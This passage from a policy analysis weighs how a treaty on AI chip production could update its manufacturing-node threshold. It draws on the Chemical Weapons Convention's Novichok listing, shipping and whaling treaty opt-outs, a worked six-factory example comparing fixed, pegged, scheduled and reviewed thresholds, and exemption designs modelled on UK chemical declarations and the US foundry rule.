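Any state can propose a change. The Director-General of the OPCW, the organization that runs the convention, has 60 days to assess its consequences. The Executive Council of 41 states has 90 days from receiving the proposal to recommend that the parties accept or reject it, which requires a two-thirds majority. If the Council recommends acceptance, the change passes unless a state objects within another 90 days. It normally takes effect for every party 180 days after the Director-General announces the approval. A proposal that nobody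 opposes can therefore take effect in about a year (90 + 90 + 180 = 360 days), and no parliament has to ratify it.

If a state objects to a proposed update, the decision goes to the next yearly conference of all the parties, which tries for consensus but can decide by two-thirds of those voting. One state can therefore delay a change but cannot block it alone. The conference also decides, by the same majority, whether a disputed proposal is technical, so a state cannot avoid this procedure just by calling the change political.

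The parties first used the simplified procedure in 1999, to speed up shipments of tiny amounts of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison used in medical tests. They did not change the schedules themselves until 2019. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned a former Russian spy, Sergei Skripal, and his daughter with one of the Novichok nerve agents, which Soviet chemists had developed in secret and which were not on the schedules at the time. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it.

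In October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of these agents to the first schedule. Russia responded with its own proposal, covering five groups of chemicals. The Executive Council recommended the Western proposal in January 2019 but could not agree to recommend Russia's. Russia then objected to the Western proposal, so the decision went to the conference in November.

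By then Russia had dropped one group from its list. The conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019, and the changes took effect on 7 June 2020. If nobody had objected, the Western proposal would have taken effect in about October 2019, roughly eight months earlier.

Russia had two reasons to settle. It would probably have lost a vote, as it had in June 2018, when the parties decided by 82 votes to 24 to let the OPCW identify the users of chemical weapons in Syria. It also won a concession, because the new entries included a class of nerve agents that the United States had studied during the Cold War. It is hard to tell which reason mattered more, but Russia had much less need to compromise in Wassenaar, where no vote was possible.

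The new listing required little of states in practice. Russia said it had no Novichok programme and so had nothing to declare, and hardly any company makes these chemicals for sale. A tighter chip threshold could require a state to report dozens of working factories, which would give it a stronger reason to object and to look for allies.

The new entries were also out of date within about ten weeks of taking effect. In August 2020, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent that the OPCW found to be similar to two of the new entries but not on the schedules. The convention still banned its use, because it prohibits using any toxic chemical as a weapon, listed or not. Only the duty to declare depends on the schedules. A chip agreement could similarly require every plant that makes AI chips to report, whatever its node, and use the threshold only to decide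 which other plants must do so, though the parties would still have to agree on what an AI chip is.

### Binding changes without a state's consent

Many governments would object to signing an agreement whose terms others could change. Chip production matters more to national power than the chemicals in fridges do, and a legislature that approved a threshold at 7 nm may not feel bound by one at 28 nm. A government that loses a vote on a threshold might leave the agreement or quietly stop complying. The United States and China in particular rarely accept rules that others can change without their consent.

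States have nevertheless accepted such rules quite often. The chemical schedules are one example, and another is the Montreal Protocol, which lets a double majority change the cuts for listed chemicals. When the US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it insisted that ordinary amendments come back to it as treaties, but for additions to the schedules it asked only for notice and a report. Senators presumably treated additions differently because they could see how little one might require, since it could add a chemical to a list but not create a new kind of inspection.

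A fixed range such as 5 nm to 28 nm would limit an AI agreement's technical body in the same way, especially if the body had no power over inspections. A narrower mandate is easier for states to agree on, but the technology moves beyond it sooner. If chipmakers started making good AI processors on 40 nm lines, the parties would again need everyone's consent to update the threshold.

Shipping treaties add an opt-out. Under the 1960 convention on safety at sea, an amendment needed the active acceptance of two-thirds of the parties, and none of the amendments adopted ever received enough acceptances to take effect. Under the 1974 version, technical amendments take effect on a set date unless more than a third of the parties, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, object. A state that objects is usually not bound, but governments rarely object, because ships that ignore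 the common standard have trouble in foreign ports.

An opt-out can exempt the states whose compliance matters most, as happened with whaling. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission adopted a ban on commercial whaling, but its rules exempt any member that objects within 90 days. Norway objected, resumed commercial whaling in 1993 and still hunts legally. The opt-out kept Norway in the Commission but exempted one of the few countries that wanted to hunt.

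A chip agreement that let states opt out of updates without penalty would work more like the whaling convention than the shipping conventions, because the states with the most undeclared production would opt out first. The parties could discourage this by allowing the others to withhold the same category of information from any state that opted out. A state that refused to declare its 28 nm plants would then receive no data on other states' 28 nm plants. Unlike with general retaliation, every state would know the size of the penalty beforehand. The penalty would do little to deter a state that cared more about keeping its own production secret than about seeing other states' data.

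The chemical procedure is also hard to transfer to an agreement that the United States and China dominate. It overcame Russia's objection because a large majority of other states could have outvoted Russia. The United States and China are unlikely to sign without the veto that Scher and colleagues' draft gives them. A silence rule would still stop a government from blocking a change just by not answering. But no vote could override a veto, so the default rule would then determine which factories had to report.

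## The update rules compared on one example

This example applies each update rule to the same six factories on the same four dates. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. The example shows how each rule behaves and what it depends on, but not how many factories a real agreement would cover.

### Six factories from 2027 to 2036

Three of the plants make AI chips. One is always at the frontier and also makes phone processors. Another stays at 5 nm. The third, in a trailing state, makes AI chips at 7 nm until it reaches 5 nm in 2033. The other three plants make only ordinary chips and start at 7 nm (for phones and cars), 16/14 nm and 28 nm.

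The frontier node is 2 nm in 2027, and a new generation arrives in 2030, 2033 and 2036. Each time, ordinary products move forward one generation, and the owners of the ordinary plants re-equip them to keep up.

| Plant | 2027 | 2030 | 2033 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier, AI and phone chips | 2 nm | 1.4 nm | 1 nm | 0.7 nm |
| 5 nm AI chips | 5 nm | 5 nm | 5 nm | 5 nm |
| AI chips, trailing state | 7 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm | 5 nm |
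| Phone and car chips | 7 nm | 5 nm | 3 nm | 2 nm |
| Ordinary, starting at 16/14 nm | 16/14 nm | 10 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm |
| Ordinary, starting at 28 nm | 28 nm | 16/14 nm | 10 nm | 7 nm |

The names "1 nm" and "0.7 nm" are placeholders. In this example, every plant counts equally, whatever its size. Owners report honestly, all parties agree on which node each plant uses, and a new threshold takes effect immediately. No ordinary plant starts making AI chips, except in one of the tests below.

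The three-year interval roughly matches the gap between TSMC's 2 nm process, which entered volume production in late 2025, and its next full generation, A14, which TSMC (2026) plans for 2028. But TSMC also sells processes in between. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026), the company intends to offer a new process for phones and PCs every year and one for AI chips every two years. If a treaty counted each of these as a generation, a lag of two would take 2 nm plants off the list by 2029, partly because of A13, which makes chips only 6% smaller in area than A14 does. The example therefore treats A16 as a version of 2 nm and A13 as a version of A14.

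Ordinary products are moving to newer nodes. In 2026 TSMC introduced a 16 nm process for the chips that drive phone displays, as a successor to a 28 nm one. It also began making 3 nm chips for cars and expects to qualify a 2 nm process for cars in 2028, a much faster shift than in the example.

The example's assumptions about AI plants are also based on fact. Scher and colleagues note that most AI chips are made with versions of TSMC's 5 nm process, which probably only two or three plants can run. Epoch AI expects China's leading foundry, SMIC, to get no further than the equivalent of 5 nm before the end of the decade. But the 2033 date for the trailing state's move to 5 nm is a guess.

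### Four rules on the same plants

The fixed threshold is 7 nm or better throughout. The pegged threshold stays two generations behind the frontier node. The scheduled threshold is 7 nm until the end of 2032 and 5 nm afterwards, because the negotiators have correctly forecast when the trailing state will upgrade.

The reviewed threshold also starts at 7 nm. Every three years, a technical body recommends the most relaxed node that still covers every AI plant. When it recommends a change, states adopt it half the time, and otherwise the old threshold stays. The figures for this rule are averages over the possible outcomes.

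Each cell in the table gives the number of ordinary plants captured, AI plants missed and decisions that states take that year.

| Rule | 2027 | 2030 | 2033 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 7 nm | 1 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 / 0 | 2 / 0 / 0 | 3 / 0 / 0 |
| Pegged, lag of two | 0 / 1 / 0 | 0 / 2 / 0 | 0 / 2 / 0 | 0 / 2 / 0 |
| Schedule | 1 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 / 0 | 2 / 0 / 0 |
| Review every three years | 1 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 / 1 | 1.5 / 0 / 1 | 2.25 / 0 / 1 |

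The fixed threshold always captures every AI plant, but by 2036 it also captures all three ordinary ones. The peg captures no ordinary plants, because they stay at least three generations behind the frontier as it advances. It misses the trailing state's AI plant from the start and the 5 nm AI plant from 2030, after which only the frontier plant has to be declared. States don't have to make any decisions under the peg, but someone has to certify the arrival of three new nodes.

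The schedule does best, but only because the example assumes the negotiators have a perfect forecast. The review does almost as well. In 2030 the technical body recommends no change, since the trailing state still makes AI chips at 7 nm. In 2033 it recommends 5 nm, and if states refuse, it tries again in 2036. The chance that they have accepted by then is 75%.

Across the four dates, the fixed threshold captures seven ordinary plants and the peg misses seven AI plants, counting each plant once per date. The peg is better than the fixed threshold only if missing an AI plant does less harm than capturing an ordinary one. The schedule captures five ordinary plants and misses no AI plants, so the peg beats it only if missing an AI plant does less than 5/7 as much harm as capturing an ordinary one. That is hard to defend if a declaration is just a short form, though a company facing inspections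 might well disagree.

Counting every plant equally exaggerates the peg's failure in 2027. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce the equivalent of about 880,000 H100s in 2026, compared with 23 million for Nvidia, so leaving out Huawei would omit less than 4% of the two companies' combined output. But that share could grow. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), citing Nikkei, reports a target of 100,000 wafers within one to two years, up from fewer than 20,000. From 2030, the peg also misses the 5 nm AI plant, and real plants of that kind make far more AI chips than China does.

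### Changing one assumption at a time

The next table adds up the results for all four dates under different assumptions. Each cell gives ordinary plants captured and AI plants missed.

| Rule | Original example | Slower node progress | AI chips from an older node | 20% chance of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 7 nm | 7 / 0 | 4 / 0 | 6 / 3 | 7 / 0 |
| Pegged, lag of two | 0 / 7 | 0 / 6 | 0 / 10 | 0 / 7 |
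| Schedule | 5 / 0 | 4 / 2 | 5 / 3 | 5 / 0 |
| Review every three years | 5.75 / 0 | 4 / 0 | 6.5 / 0.9 | 6.4 / 0 |

In the slower case, a new generation arrives every six years instead of three, and the other plants also advance half as fast. The trailing state is still at 7 nm in 2036, but the schedule relaxes the threshold to 5 nm in 2033 and so misses that state's AI plant. The schedule captures the same number of ordinary plants as the fixed threshold but misses an AI plant twice, so it ranks behind both the fixed threshold and the review instead of first.

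Progress may slow. According to TrendForce's *TSMC A14 Validation Nears 90% of Target* (2026), TSMC's chairman said that developing a node such as A14, building the capacity and reaching high volume now takes five to seven years. Companies work on several nodes at once, so the gap between nodes can be shorter, but the long lead time still makes an early relaxation date riskier.

In the older-node case, the plant that started at 28 nm reaches 16/14 nm in 2030, begins making AI chips and stays at that node. The fixed threshold and the schedule both miss it three times. The review catches it half the time in 2030 and is more likely to have caught it by each later date, so on average it misses about 0.9 plants in total. The review becomes the best of the four rules at finding AI plants, but it also captures slightly more ordinary ones.

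This could happen by stacking logic dies on top of each other. Huawei plans its first AI chip with stacked logic dies for 2030, according to Epoch AI. SMIC's next process should fit about 137 million transistors into each square millimetre, so two layers would hold 274 million in the same area, more than the 224 million of the 3 nm process Nvidia uses for its latest chips. But two layers need more wafers and give off more heat. Stacking is far less certain to make 16/14 nm competitive, though better algorithms would help there too.

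The rankings stay the same if states are less likely to agree. If they adopt only 20% of recommended changes, the review captures 6.4 ordinary plants on average, still between the figures for the schedule and the fixed threshold. Even in the older-node case, it would miss about two AI plants in total, compared with three for the fixed threshold. The review can't do worse than the fixed threshold as long as the old threshold stays in place after a failed review and the body's recommendations are sound.

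The default rule matters much more. Suppose states have to renew the threshold every three years, it lapses when a review fails, and a later review can restore it. With a 50% chance of agreement, the three reviews leave an average of 4.5 AI plants undeclared. With a 20% chance, the average is 7.2, slightly worse than under the peg, so review becomes the most dangerous of the rules when it would otherwise have been among the safest.

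The peg's perfect result on ordinary plants also depends on the process assumed for the phone and car plant. If that plant starts at 3 nm in 2027, which is closer to TSMC's actual plans for car chips, it stays one generation behind the frontier and the peg captures it at every date. The peg then captures four ordinary plants and still misses seven AI plants. The other three rules' results don't change, because they already captured that plant.

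### Forms for many plants, inspections for a few

A node threshold alone can't separate the phone and car plant from the trailing state's AI plant in 2027, because both are at 7 nm. Combined designs add a second threshold or a second criterion. Kumar and Manning similarly suggest that as a fixed threshold covers more AI models, governments can lighten the duties on less risky models or exclude some models altogether.

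One combination is to require a short form from every logic plant at 28 nm or better and inspect only those above a stricter, regularly reviewed threshold. The Chemical Weapons Convention already sets separate thresholds for declaration and inspection. The UK government's *Annual past electronic declaration for Schedule 2 chemicals* (2025) explains that companies must declare a site that uses more than 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne of a Schedule 2 chemical, depending on the chemical. International inspectors may visit only sites above ten times those amounts. For Schedule 3 chemicals, declarations start at 30 tonnes and inspections at 200 tonnes. Companies below the Schedule 2 declaration threshold still give the British government basic figures, which it adds to the national total.

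In the example, all six plants would file a form at every date. Owners of ordinary plants would file 12 forms, and inspectors would visit an average of 5.75 ordinary plants, the same as under the review alone. The forms would help in the older-node case, because the other parties would learn about the new AI plant in 2030 even if states refused to move the inspection threshold. That refusal would still delay inspections.

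The form could require little detail. On Britain's form for common organic chemicals, described in the UK government's *Annual past electronic declaration for discrete organic chemicals (DOC) and PSF-chemicals* (2025), sites report their number of plants and a production range instead of exact quantities. A chip plant could likewise report whether it had made no AI chips, up to 20,000 H100-equivalents, or more than that. Ranges protect trade secrets, but they make it harder to check a plant's figures against those of the companies that package its chips.

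The new dispute would be over plants between the two thresholds. If a state reported no AI chips from a 16/14 nm plant, rivals would have only that report to rely on and would soon ask for a visit. The agreement could allow a few inspections a year below the inspection threshold, but the companies inspected would then face the burden that the lower tier was meant to spare them.

If negotiators based the inspection threshold on AI chip output instead of a node, they would also have to decide which plants' output to add together. The British chemical guidance counts all plants on one site together. If a chemical has a 100 kg threshold, three plants making 50, 30 and 45 kg must all be declared because their total is 125 kg, while three making 20, 25 and 15 kg need not be because theirs is 60 kg. The same method would stop a chipmaker from avoiding inspection by dividing its output among buildings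 on one site, but not by dividing it among distant sites.

### A peg with a floor for AI plants

In the original example, a peg with an absolute floor at 7 nm that applies only to AI plants captures every AI plant and no ordinary plants.

The weak point is the level of the floor. In the older-node case, the new AI plant is at 16/14 nm, and the agreement fails to cover it three times, just as a fixed threshold at 7 nm does. A floor at 28 nm would cover it, but every AI plant in the example would then be declarable without the peg. The peg would add only plants near the frontier whose owners say they make no AI chips. Adding them is still useful, because those plants could make very good AI chips if their owners changed their minds.

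This design gives companies a strong reason to dispute whether a plant makes AI chips. Scher and colleagues concede that there is no sharp boundary between AI chips and other advanced chips, and their definition may include hardware that was designed for another purpose but works well for AI. A gaming graphics processor might qualify. The parties would also have to decide how to treat a mixed plant like the one at the frontier, where one AI customer could make the whole factory declarable. Requiring AI chips to make up a minimum share of output would spare plants with only a few AI orders, but a very large plant could then make many AI chips and stay below that share.

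### Exemptions from a fixed line

A fixed threshold at 28 nm could also exempt any plant whose owner shows that it makes no AI chips. In the example, this rule gives the best result, capturing no ordinary plants and missing no AI plants, even when AI production spreads to 16/14 nm. The threshold would never need updating, but someone would have to rule on each exemption. If exemptions need renewing at all four dates, the original example would require 12 rulings, compared with three reviews.

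The chemical convention has exemptions of this kind. According to the UK government's guidance on organic chemicals, a site that makes only hydrocarbons or explosives does not have to declare them. If any plant on the site also makes another organic chemical covered by the rules, the exemption ends and the hydrocarbons or explosives count too. A chip agreement could similarly exempt a site that makes only phone and car chips, but require full reports on the whole site once it accepts an order for AI chips.

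That order could come quickly. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reported that Huawei's Kirin 9000S phone processor and its Ascend 910B AI chip came from the same SMIC plant, and that Huawei had prioritized the AI chip because capacity was short. Since a wafer takes about three months to make, a plant that received a yearly exemption in January could ship AI dies by April. The other parties would probably want surprise visits as well as advance notice of such orders.

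Experts may also disagree about what a plant can make. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) found that SMIC could make a phone processor on its N+3 process but judged the process unsuitable for large AI chips, because too few would work. Epoch AI, by contrast, says Huawei's current AI chip uses N+3, with two dies of about 400 square millimetres instead of the 665 in its predecessor. Smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect.

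An exemption can go out of date without any change of node, because a plant can become a practical source of AI chips just by improving its existing process. In a simple model, the share of working dies is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the die's area. With 0.5 defects per square centimetre, about 61% of 100-square-millimetre phone chips work but only 14% of 400-square-millimetre AI dies. If the plant reduces defects to 0.1, the shares rise to 90% and 67%. The real gap between phone chips and AI dies is smaller, since designers can rescue some faulty AI dies by switching off the broken parts. An exemption should therefore depend on regular checks of what the plant ships rather than a past judgement that it could not make AI chips.

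The US Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2025 rule already combines a fixed node with exemptions. Companies can avoid its 16/14 nm presumption if, for example, the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, a further provision raises the limit for packages without HBM to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* also describes a limit that depends on the year and on whether the package contains HBM.

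The American rule combines a fixed node, an exemption and a schedule. Raising the limit from 35 to 40 billion transistors in two years is equivalent to doubling it about every ten years, which is much slower than the recent growth in transistor density. If transistor counts in ordinary processors grow in line with density, more of these processors will exceed the limit and lose the exemption. Officials can change the schedule or approve more designers. Under a treaty, the parties would have to agree on any change, which brings back the problem the fixed node was meant to avoid.

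The hardest argument would be over who has to prove whether a plant makes AI chips. A state can hide production by keeping inspectors out if its plants are exempt until someone shows that they make AI chips, but an owner who has to prove that a plant doesn't make them may need to reveal customers' designs. The January 2025 rule puts the burden on the companies that want an exemption. From April 2026, a chip designer that had applied for approval could keep a provisional exemption for no more than 180 days. A similar deadline in a treaty would stop a government from keeping a plant exempt by delaying the evidence, but it would also let a hostile technical body end the exemption by delaying its ruling.

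Scher and colleagues' draft puts the burden in the same place for plants that leave AI production. Monitoring ends only after the technical body has overseen the plant's closure or conversion and found it satisfactory. A plant that has never made AI chips has no conversion to oversee, so the parties would have to agree on other evidence, such as packaging records or samples of finished chips.
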